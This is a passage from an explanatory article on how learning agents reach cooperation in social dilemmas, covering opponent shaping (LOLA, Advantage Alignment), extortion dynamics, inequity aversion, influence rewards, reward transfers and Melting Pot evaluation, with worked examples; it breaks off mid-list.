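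The test becomes impractical as the number of possible observations grows. It requires four comparisons for win-stay lose-shift, one per state, but would require too many to list for an agent in a grid world. Such an agent also reaches most outcomes through long sequences of steps in which no single action counts as cooperating or defecting.

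## What changes when agents take account of one another's learning?

An independent learner adjusts to changes in its partner's behaviour after they happen. An agent that expects its partner to learn can also act so that cooperating earns the partner more reward than defecting, and the partner learns to cooperate. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It is another way for agents to reach cooperation, besides optimistic starting estimates and lucky samples.

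### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the returns the agents can expect. A naive learner, as this literature calls it, treats θ₂ as fixed and changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁. A LOLA agent first predicts the step that a naive partner would take next, and then tries to raise V₁ as it will be after that step. Since the partner's step depends on θ₁, the update gains an extra term:

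θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ is the agent's learning rate and η is the partner's. The term with δ alone is the naive learner's step. In the term with δη, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains when the partner's policy shifts, and the mixed derivative measures how a change in the agent's own policy alters what the partner learns.

In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent might face a partner that cooperates with probability y whatever happened before. The agent cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperated and with probability q after it defected. Over many rounds, the partner earns an average of 3[q + (p − q)y] − y per round. The partner therefore gains by raising y only if 3(p − q) > 1, that is, if p exceeds q by more than 1/3.

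Suppose y, p and q all start at 0.5. The agent responds to both moves in the same way, so the partner learns to defect. A naive agent would lower p and q, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 each time, giving a slope of −0.5 for each. A LOLA agent with η = 0.2 also considers how p and q affect the partner's learning. Raising y increases the agent's payoff by 3 per unit. Raising p strengthens the partner's incentive to cooperate by 3 per unit, and raising q weakens it by 3. This adds 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8 to the slope for p and subtracts 1.8 from the slope for q. The totals are +1.3 and −2.3, so the agent learns to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat.

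Tit-for-tat was not stable for the independent learners in the previous section, because a patient agent gets more reward by cooperating than by retaliating. The extra term makes up for the reward an agent loses by retaliating, because it includes the effect of retaliation on what the partner learns.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs with exactly calculated returns, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. By the paper's measure, the LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0 per cent of the time and the naive learners 20.8 per cent. The 20.8 per cent does not mean that a fifth of the naive learners cooperated, since that would have raised their average to about −1.8. When the agents had to estimate their returns from sampled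 games, the LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 66.4 per cent of the time and averaged −1.17.

One flaw in LOLA is that two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return, and notes that LOLA can push agents away from stable outcomes. Correcting the assumption in one agent did not help in Foerster and colleagues' test. An agent that expected its partner to use LOLA earned −1.17 and its LOLA partner earned −1.14, while two ordinary LOLA agents earned −1.04 each.

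Later methods each fix part of this problem. COLA looks for update rules that are consistent with each other. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a variant that has stronger guarantees of convergence (*LOQA*, 2024). LOQA works on the partner's estimates of how valuable its own actions are, instead of the partner's parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) targets what the other agents believe.

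### The Advantage Alignment update

LOLA also requires a lot of computation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out that its computational demands grow with the square of the number of parameters, and they train language models with a less demanding method, Advantage Alignment. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived that method by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own return and that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value, so it favours actions with higher values.

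Suppose the partner's earlier move in the game turned out well for the agent. The agent can encourage that move by doing something now that benefits the partner. This works because the partner will make the move more often if the move's value to the partner rises, and that value includes everything that follows. If the earlier move turned out badly for the agent, the agent can discourage it by doing something that hurts the partner.

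The formula uses advantages. A player's advantage A(t) is how much more it can expect after the moves in round t than it could expect before them. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage with

A*₁(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] · A₂(t)

and then changes the policy in the usual way, by the average over many games of

Σ γᵗ · A*₁(t) · ∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ).

The last factor is the direction of change in θ₁ that makes the agent's move in round t more likely. A positive A*₁(t) thus makes the move more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The parts of A*₁(t) do the following:

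- A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage from the current moves, and it is all that an independent learner would use.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's past advantages, with more weight on recent rounds. It is positive if the game has gone better for the agent than expected.
- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage from the current moves. Multiplied by a positive sum, it favours moves that help the partner. Multiplied by a negative sum, it favours moves that hurt the partner.
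- β sets the weight of the whole addition. In the derivation it describes how strongly the partner prefers better actions, but in practice the experimenter chooses it.

The donation game again serves as an example, with b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the weight Duque and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the start of training, each player cooperates or defects with equal probability. A round is then worth 1 on average whatever happened before, so each player's advantage is its payoff minus 1. Averaged over the partner's two possible moves, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for the partner.

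If the agent cooperated in the last round and the partner defected, the agent's payoff was −1 and its advantage −2. The sum in brackets is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. This adds 0.3 × 0.9 × (−1.8) × 1.5 = −0.73 to the total for cooperating, making it −1.23. An independent learner's total would be −0.5 in this and every other case. The table gives the totals after one round and after two identical rounds, with the agent's own move listed first.

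| Earlier moves | Agent's advantage per round | Total for cooperating after one such round | After two such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +1 | −0.14 | +0.19 |
| CD | −2 | −1.23 | −1.89 |
| DC | +2 | +0.23 | +0.89 |
| DD | −1 | −0.86 | −1.19 |

One round of mutual cooperation nearly cancels the disadvantage of cooperating again, and a second makes cooperation the favoured move. A partner's defection has the opposite effect. In the DC row, the agent has just defected against a cooperator, and the formula now favours cooperating, as tit-for-tat would.

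Much as the table suggests, Duque and colleagues' trained agents learned a strategy that, averaged over ten runs, was close to tit-for-tat in games of 16 rounds. In the experiments, the researchers weighted all past rounds equally and divided by the length of the game so far, because this worked better than the discounted sum. In a bargaining game, agents trained by an ordinary method to maximise the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a partner that always made the greediest proposal.

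The method cannot get agents out of every bad outcome. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes when each agent's policy is already a best reply to the other's. They present this as a virtue because it preserves good outcomes, but two agents that always defect are also playing best replies to each other. The term can steer agents away from defection early in training, but it has no effect once both always defect.

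The result also depends on β. Duque and colleagues trained agents in a seven-player game in which apples stop regrowing once a bush is bare. At β = 0.5, the agents in most runs learned to eat as fast as they could. At β = 1, they guarded their own bushes and drove others off. At β = 2, they moved between bushes and left some apples on each. This produced the highest collective return, but greedy outsiders could exploit them. With more than two players, the formula multiplies the agent's past advantages by the sum of everyone else's current advantages. It therefore favours helping or hurting the others as a group, regardless of which of them caused the agent's gains or losses.

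### From extortion to cooperation

According to Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, agents that try to steer each other for their own benefit end up cooperating by first learning to extort. A naive learner does whatever earns it more, so a shaping agent can make cooperation only slightly better for it than defection. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose the shaping agent cooperates after half of the naive learner's cooperative moves and never after a defection. The naive learner earns 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 per round if it always cooperates and 0 if it always defects. It therefore learns to cooperate all the time, and the shaping agent earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 per round, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. In the paper's simulations, learning-aware agents found extortionate strategies against naive learners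 even when they started out always defecting.

Two extortioners cannot both take the larger share. If both use the strategy above, they soon stop cooperating and both earn nothing. But a cooperative move, which lowers a player's payoff by 1, still makes the other player 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which adds 1.5 on average. Each player therefore gains by cooperating more often, and this increases the other player's reward for cooperating. When Meulemans and colleagues let agents with extortionate strategies learn against each other, the strategies became cooperative.

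This account predicts that learning-aware agents need both naive learners and other learning-aware agents as partners in order to learn to cooperate. Naive learners give them a reason to leave mutual defection and learn extortion, and other learning-aware agents give them a reason to soften extortion into cooperation. As predicted, mixed groups in the simulations learned to cooperate, while groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in groups without naive learners never see a partner learn, so they can't learn from experience that defecting now makes others less cooperative later.

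The same account explains why LOLA agents in experiments by Meulemans and colleagues cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead but did badly when they looked many steps ahead. A LOLA agent imagines its partner learning naively from the partner's present policy. After a few steps, the imagined partner still resembles the actual LOLA agent, so the agent is in effect preparing for both a naive learner and a fellow extortioner. After many steps, the imagined partner has become an ordinary naive learner. When the researchers fixed the policy of an agent that had looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner. The LOLA agents' low payoffs therefore came from trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection.

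### Not knowing who the partner is

All these methods either contain a model of how the partner learns or divide agents into fast, naive learners and slow learners that observe them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses neither approach. Its agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator, which is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent had a small neural network that took the whole history of the current game as input.

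An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. The first was a standard actor-critic method, used by agents that were independent learners. The second, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next observation, action and reward. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions with better simulated results. The researchers then retrain the network on the new games and repeat the process. Both kinds of agent converged to cooperation with other learning agents across ten runs with different random starting points.

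Two changes to the set-up led to mutual defection instead. In one, the agents received their partner's identity at the start of each game, as either the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a marker for a learning agent. In the other, the agents trained only against another learning agent.

Having to identify its partner makes an agent responsive. In a simplified case, a fixed partner reacts only to the agent's last move. Cooperating with this partner is worthwhile only if it raises the partner's probability of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points, since the agent gives up 1 and can gain 2. If the partner's probabilities of cooperating after the agent cooperates and after it defects are random, this happens in one case in eight. An agent that does not know its partner therefore has to try some moves, watch the replies and settle on cooperation or defection accordingly. This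 adjustment, called in-context learning, takes place within a single game while the network's weights stay the same.

An agent that behaves like this with strangers also does so with other learning agents, because at first it cannot tell them apart. This makes it a naive learner on a small scale, which another agent can benefit from shaping. If each agent knows its partner from the start, it can keep one policy for fixed strategies and another for learning agents. It then no longer has to respond to a learning partner's moves, so that partner has nothing to shape, and the two act as ordinary independent learners again. Son and colleagues also saw cooperation fall in one setting when agents could recognize individuals, but they attributed this to the extra learning that retaliation then required.

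Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, and it learned to find good replies within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. Mutual cooperation would have earned the new agent 1 per round. It earned about 0.9 with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with the actor-critic method. Finally, they let two extortionate agents learn against each other. Agents using predictive policy improvement moved to cooperation. Actor-critic agents moved towards it at first, but with some of the five seeds they fell back into defection.

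The identity test is the best evidence for the explanation, because the agents still met the same variety of partners and the only change was that they no longer had to work out who those partners were. The test without fixed strategies is harder to interpret for predictive policy improvement, because the researchers also replaced the network's pretraining games, which had been between fixed strategies. All of these results come from one game with two moves, and the actor-critic agents' relapses suggest that the final step from extortion to cooperation is fragile, at least outside a mixed group.

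### What the methods need and what they permit

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from the partner's behaviour in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins without regard to colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, while those that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60 per cent of the time.

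Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages but not its parameters, so whoever runs the training must see both agents' rewards. Piche and colleagues note that the finished policy no longer needs this information, but two companies that want to train their agents separately would still need it during training. This requirement matters less to a single developer, who could also train the agents on their joint reward, but that would produce easily exploited cooperators like those in the bargaining game.

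In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) further reduce what an agent has to know. They use a network to find a learning rule that depends only on the agent's own payoffs and observations during play. In tournaments over several games, agents with this rule had the best average score, both overall and against copies of themselves. However, when copies met during the search for the rule, Lee and colleagues scored each by the average of their two payoffs. The cooperation between copies therefore does not show what a purely selfish objective would have produced.

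A more serious worry is that agents can use these techniques to exploit others as readily as to cooperate with them. Foerster and colleagues call LOLA a way to exploit a naive learner. In their experiment, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Two naive learners playing each other earned −1.99 each, so both agents gained, but the naive learner gained less. Meulemans and colleagues' agents were less generous in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, coaxing naive partners into cooperating and then exploiting them towards the end.

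In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, the naive learner's best defence would have been to adopt LOLA too, which would have raised its payoff from −1.54 to −1.04. This defence is available only to agents whose designers can give them the same ability. Cooperation in these studies arises largely between agents with similar learning abilities, and a simpler agent is likely to receive a lower payoff.

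A shaping agent learns a conditional response tuned to the partners it has learned with. Two shaping agents that have settled into cooperation comply with the norm of never defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. The extortioner in the example above may have learned by the same method, but because its partner is a naive learner, it defects after half of the partner's cooperative moves. This breaks the norm, which applies to naive partners too.

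The training also does not teach the agent to judge who broke a rule. The sum in the Advantage Alignment formula measures only how well the agent has done. After mutual defection the sum is negative, so the formula favours hurting the partner, even though the agent defected too. After the agent has exploited a cooperator the sum is positive, so the formula favours cooperation because the agent did well, and nothing in it represents the exploitation as wrong. Weis and colleagues' agents can predict a partner's next move from its earlier ones, but they have no way to represent what the partner ought to do.

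## What does cooperation consist of when it takes many steps?

Most of the agents discussed so far choose between two moves, cooperating and defecting. In a grid world, an agent steps, turns, fires a beam or stands still, and none of these moves is cooperative in itself. A left turn may begin a trip to clean the river or an attack on a neighbour. Only the whole policy can be cooperative, so researchers have to decide which policies count as cooperation.

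### Labelling a policy

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection. For one policy from each set, two agents play the game in every pairing of those two policies, including each policy with itself, and their long-term returns replace the payoffs R, P, T and S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, these returns meet the same four conditions as the payoffs of a one-shot dilemma.

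Researchers sort policies into the two sets by measuring some behaviour and choosing two thresholds. If the behaviour is aggression, a policy that scores below the lower threshold counts as cooperation, and one that scores above the upper threshold counts as defection. Policies in between belong to neither set, because cooperativeness is a matter of degree.

In practice, researchers have also chosen cooperators and defectors in other ways. Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from training settings that produced little aggression and defectors from settings that produced a lot. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the definition to larger groups and created the two types by restricting what agents could do. They made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators by preventing agents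 from picking apples where few were left. They then compared what a cooperator and a defector would earn for each number of cooperators among the others, as in the table for the public goods game.

### Same payoffs, opposite responses

In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple is replaced some time after an agent takes it. Each agent can fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in the game. They varied how quickly apples returned and how long a hit agent stayed away, and examined the agents' behaviour after 40 million training steps, or 40,000 games of 1,000 steps. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit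 removed the rival for longer.

In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey. When one touches it, every hunter within a certain distance gets a reward, and each gets more if both are there. Leibo and colleagues varied this distance and the bonus for joint captures, and measured the average number of hunters per capture. Larger distances and bonuses led to more joint hunting. Some agents found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner, but both strategies score the same on hunters per capture.

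When the researchers calculated payoff tables for the two games, both produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, although some settings of Wolfpack produced Chicken or the Stag Hunt. An analysis based only on payoffs would therefore treat the games alike. Yet one of three changes to the agents had opposite effects:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | more defection | more defection |
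| Larger store of past experience | less defection | less defection |
| Larger neural network | more defection | less defection |

Leibo and colleagues explain the last row by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, defection is harder because an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival but has to take aim to hit it. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because an agent can hunt alone while ignoring its partner, but joint hunting takes coordination. A larger network makes the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn.

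The result in the first row is the opposite of the one in the repeated donation game, where patience supported cooperation because a partner's retaliation came later. In Gathering, the benefit of defection comes later, because an agent spends time attacking before it has the apples to itself. Whether patience helps cooperation therefore depends on when the gains and losses from defecting arrive, which a payoff table doesn't show.

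### Making inequality costly

Hughes and colleagues introduced two five-agent games that later researchers have used widely. In Cleanup, as in Oldenburg and Tan's simulated world, waste in a river slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level of waste none grow. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple. Each game of Cleanup starts just above that level of waste, so an agent has to leave the apple field and clean the river, which earns no reward, before any of them can eat.

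In Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back in any step depends on how many other apples are within two squares. The chance is 5 per cent with three or more, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none, so a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. Cooperating in Harvest therefore means holding back from picking apples, rather than doing something extra as in Cleanup. In both games an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

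Ordinary actor-critic learners did badly in both. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model from economics in which people dislike inequality, and replaced each agent's reward r with

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents. Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count less. A running total is needed because agents eat at different moments, so comparing single steps would show inequality whenever any agent ate. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind the others, which the researchers loosely call envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they call guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

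Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. In that step, the leader loses 0.05/4 × 4 × 8 = 0.4 through guilt, and each of the others loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 through envy. If one of the four fines the leader, the leader's total drops to −40 and the punisher's drops to 1. The punisher then loses 5/4 × 3 = 3.75 through envy because it is 1 behind each of the other three, and 0.05/4 × 41 = 0.51 through guilt because it is 41 ahead of the former leader. Including the 1 it gave up to impose the fine, it loses about 5.26 instead of 10, so fining the leader immediately leaves it better off, although it brings in no apples.

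The guilt penalty worked in Cleanup, and the envy penalty worked in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to cooperate, and two of the five did large amounts of cleaning. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this produces more apples for the others. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to sustain the apple supply, because it fined those who took too many.

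Hughes and colleagues attribute these effects to timing. Overharvesting reduces an agent's rewards much later, which makes the connection hard to learn, whereas the penalties arrive at once. When they delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared.

Both solutions have drawbacks. The envious agent's policing in Harvest wasted a large share of the group's rewards on fines. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so cooperation only works if most of the group is guilty.

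### Altruism and fairness together

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave agents a direct interest in others' rewards as well as a dislike of inequality. For two agents with future returns R₁ and R₂, the first agent maximises

u = [ w · R₁^ρ + (1 − w) · R₂^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

where w is its weight on its own return. With ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ make unequal returns less attractive. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Two returns of 10 are then worth 10 to the agent. If the partner gets all 20 they are worth only 3.4, and if the agent gets all 20 they are worth 0.05.

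The researchers trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They called an agent a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times in a 1,000-step game, and a free-rider otherwise. They ran each method ten times.

| What the agents maximised | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans | Joint reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
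| Inequality-averse reward | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| The pair's average reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Own reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 |

Even selfish pairs always included a cleaner, presumably because a lone cleaner still gets some apples. Pairs that shared all their rewards equally also left the cleaning to one agent, although they would have earned more by splitting the work. Sharing rewards equally removes the conflict of interest but doesn't guarantee that agents find the best way to work together.

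The table's results also depend on the threshold of 50, which makes an agent that cleans 49 times a free-rider. Hughes and colleagues count their successful groups as cooperating, although three agents in those groups left most of the cleaning to others. If those three cleaned fewer than 50 times, they would be free-riders by this standard. Wei and colleagues have a reason to prefer shared work, because it produced more apples in their game. However, when the cleaning beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs.

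### Rewarding influence

Agents that compare incomes have to know one another's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this requirement by paying agents an extra reward for changing what others do. Agent k's influence reward is

cₖ = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

summed over the other agents j. The first distribution contains the probabilities of j's next action given what k actually did. The second averages over everything k might have done instead. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

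For example, k moves half the time and stands still the other half. Its neighbour goes north with probability 0.8 when k moves and 0.2 when k stands still, so the average probability is 0.5. When k moves, its influence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the neighbour ignored k, the influence would be zero.

Agents with this reward collected more apples as a group in both Cleanup and Harvest than ordinary learners or learners that saw the others' actions but got no reward for influence. They exceeded the best earlier collective scores, 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, which came from agents that could see one another's rewards. In the basic version, the training program read the other agents' action probabilities directly. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions from observation, and the benefit remained.

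One trained agent in Cleanup shows how influence can help. It walked only when heading for an apple and otherwise stood still. A neighbour could therefore infer from its movement that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view, and an agent at the river could infer from its stillness that no apples had appeared yet.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be unfriendly. For example, an agent can influence its neighbours by scaring them away from an apple tree. The risk is smaller when agents earn the influence reward only through messages, because listeners have no reason to act on a message that doesn't help them. In that version, agents whose behaviour responded more to messages also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

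### Payments between agents

Agents can also change one another's incentives by giving rewards. In early schemes, an agent could give part of its reward to another agent. In a later scheme, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents), each agent learns how much reward to give others for their actions. MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange) uses tokens of fixed value, which makes it sensitive to the scale of the payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a token must be worth at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3 for cooperation to be the better move. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum is 1. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten raises the minimum to 10, although the dilemma is the same.

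Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replace the fixed token with a difference between rewards. Their method, DRIVE, works as follows:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected announces its reward u to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward in the current round of training minus u.
3. The announcing agent adds the lowest reply it received to its reward.
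4. Every agent that replied subtracts the lowest reply it gave from its own reward.

Suppose an agent in the donation game has exploited its partner so often that the partner's average is −1. The agent announces 3, and the partner replies −1 − 3 = −4. The defecting agent ends up with −1 and the partner with 3, so they have swapped payoffs. Cooperating is then better whichever move the partner makes, and Altmann and colleagues prove that this holds for every Prisoner's Dilemma.

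The proof relies on a complete swap, which takes repeated exploitation. After long mutual cooperation, the partner's average is still close to 2. Its reply to a first defection is about −1, which leaves the defector with about 2, the same as cooperating would have earned. The penalty becomes large only as further defections lower the partner's average.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and a 12-agent version of Harvest, with 20 runs for each method. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the two grid games, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then made the rewards grow, shrink, jump or oscillate during training. DRIVE stayed as cooperative as before, except for brief dips when oscillation brought the rewards close to zero, while MATE became less cooperative in nearly every case.

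The comparison with inequality aversion is less informative. Altmann and colleagues used α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that had suited Cleanup and Harvest. Under their payoff formulas, a guilty defector in the donation game keeps 3 − 0.05 × 4 = 2.8, still more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Guilt would remove the temptation to defect only if β exceeded 1/4, so the method's failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to be expected.

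DRIVE also depends on honesty. An agent can invent a low reply and penalize a neighbour that did nothing wrong. If nobody replies, the agents go back to being ordinary independent learners. An enforceable contract would bind agents to the transfers they agreed to, but DRIVE assumes that they follow the procedure.

Agents can also respond to a defector by leaving. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) found that agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to cut off defectors as a result of learning to cooperate. Ostracism then strengthened cooperation but could not start it.

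### Working back from good outcomes

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) begin with examples of good and bad outcomes, whereas the methods above begin with a motive or mechanism that researchers expect to help. They simulated 500 games in which two agents moved at random around a tree with 16 apples, and removed some of the apples halfway through. They scored each game by comparing it with an undisturbed one on four measures: how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how unequal consumption was and how long agents went between apples.

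The next step was to find a reward function under which better games earn more. For each pair of games in which game 1 scored higher than game 2, the method minimises

max(0, δ − [ total reward in game 1 − total reward in game 2 ])

This is zero once the better game's total exceeds the worse game's by at least δ. The most successful reward function was a weighted sum of six features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest apple. The researchers trained new agents on this function combined with a reward for their own apples.

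These agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of 500 test games. In a larger world with four agents and three trees, they did so in 6 of 50 games, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for their own apples. They also ate more, about 23 apples per game compared with 17.

The method still needed a lot of human knowledge. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues designed the six features by hand and selected this version from 27 configurations. The agents could also see the whole grid. On the resilience score, the two-agent version was not significantly better than QMIX, an established method for training agents as a team.

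### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that have trained together may cooperate only because they have learned roles that complement each other. An agent that has learned to pick apples while two others clean will end up with no apples in a group where everyone has learned to pick and nobody cleans. Testing it with its training partners won't reveal this weakness.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of tests for this problem. Agents train in a game and then play it in separate test scenarios, with unfamiliar partners and in unfamiliar situations. The researchers used reinforcement learning to help create the scenarios. An agent's partners are part of its environment, so training new partners produces a new test with little manual design. The first version had more than 80 scenarios, covering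 social dilemmas, reciprocity, resource sharing and task division. The researchers tested standard learning algorithms on these scenarios and found weaknesses that had not been apparent from training performance.

Good results in Melting Pot games don't always come from this test. *CoDreamer* (2024), a method in which agents communicate to predict their environment, used four of the games but left out the test scenarios. It also gave every agent the sum of all agents' rewards, which removes the social dilemma.

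The clearest weakness found in other experiments is exploitation by outsiders. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents were vulnerable to it, as were the Advantage Alignment agents that had learned to leave apples on each bush. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested unfamiliar behaviour by having one of the two agents move at random for 150 of 5,000 steps, but such a partner is much less of a threat than one that has learned to exploit restraint.

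### What an observer can measure

Researchers usually describe the behaviour of a trained group with a few numbers. Hughes and colleagues report the total reward, the average time at which agents collect rewards (later is more sustainable), the amount of waste cleaned and the equality of the agents' returns. They calculate equality as

E = 1 − Σ Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σ Rᵢ)

Two agents with returns of 30 and 10 score 0.75 for equality. Wei and colleagues use N − 1 in place of N, so that a group in which one agent gets everything scores 0. Under their formula, the agents with returns of 30 and 10 score 0.5, so readers can't compare the equality figures in the two papers directly.

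These numbers describe how a group has done, but they are not a rule for its members. If an observer records that two of five agents do nearly all the cleaning in Cleanup, the record is consistent with several rules: that these two must clean, that whoever is nearest to the river must clean, or that somebody must clean when apples run short. It is also consistent with agents that follow no rule and have learned where they earn most. If one of the two stops cleaning, the total falls, but the observer cannot tell from the total whether that agent has broken a rule or whether another agent should have taken over. The explicit norm about the polluted river would answer both questions, because it specifies who must act, at what level of pollution and by when.

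Even a measure of individual behavior can mislead. In Gathering, when apples reappeared faster than an agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because they had nothing to gain from it. A low rate of beam use therefore doesn't show whether an agent refrains from attacking when apples are scarce or was trained where they were plentiful.

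## Can agents learn norms from being punished?

Punishment lowers an agent's reward, and it can also show which behavior the group rejects. In the Harvest game, a single envious agent protected the apples by fining those who took too many. It fined them because it disliked having less than the others, and no agent in the group classified behavior as permitted or forbidden. Two later experiments added this distinction. In one, the experimenters wrote it into the game, and in the other, the agents learned it from one another's punishments.

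### A taboo written into the game

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tests whether punishment can teach learning agents a rule that benefits them. The agents move around a grid world in groups of eight and gain 4 points for each berry they eat. Berries come in 24 colours and grow back so quickly that agents don't have to compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each berry it eats earns only 1 point. By then it has usually eaten other berries too, so it has trouble learning which one caused the loss. The poison harms only the eater, so the game is not a social dilemma.

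Every agent has a beam that costs the user 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

- **No rule.** Agents can eat any berry without consequences from the others, and punishing never pays.
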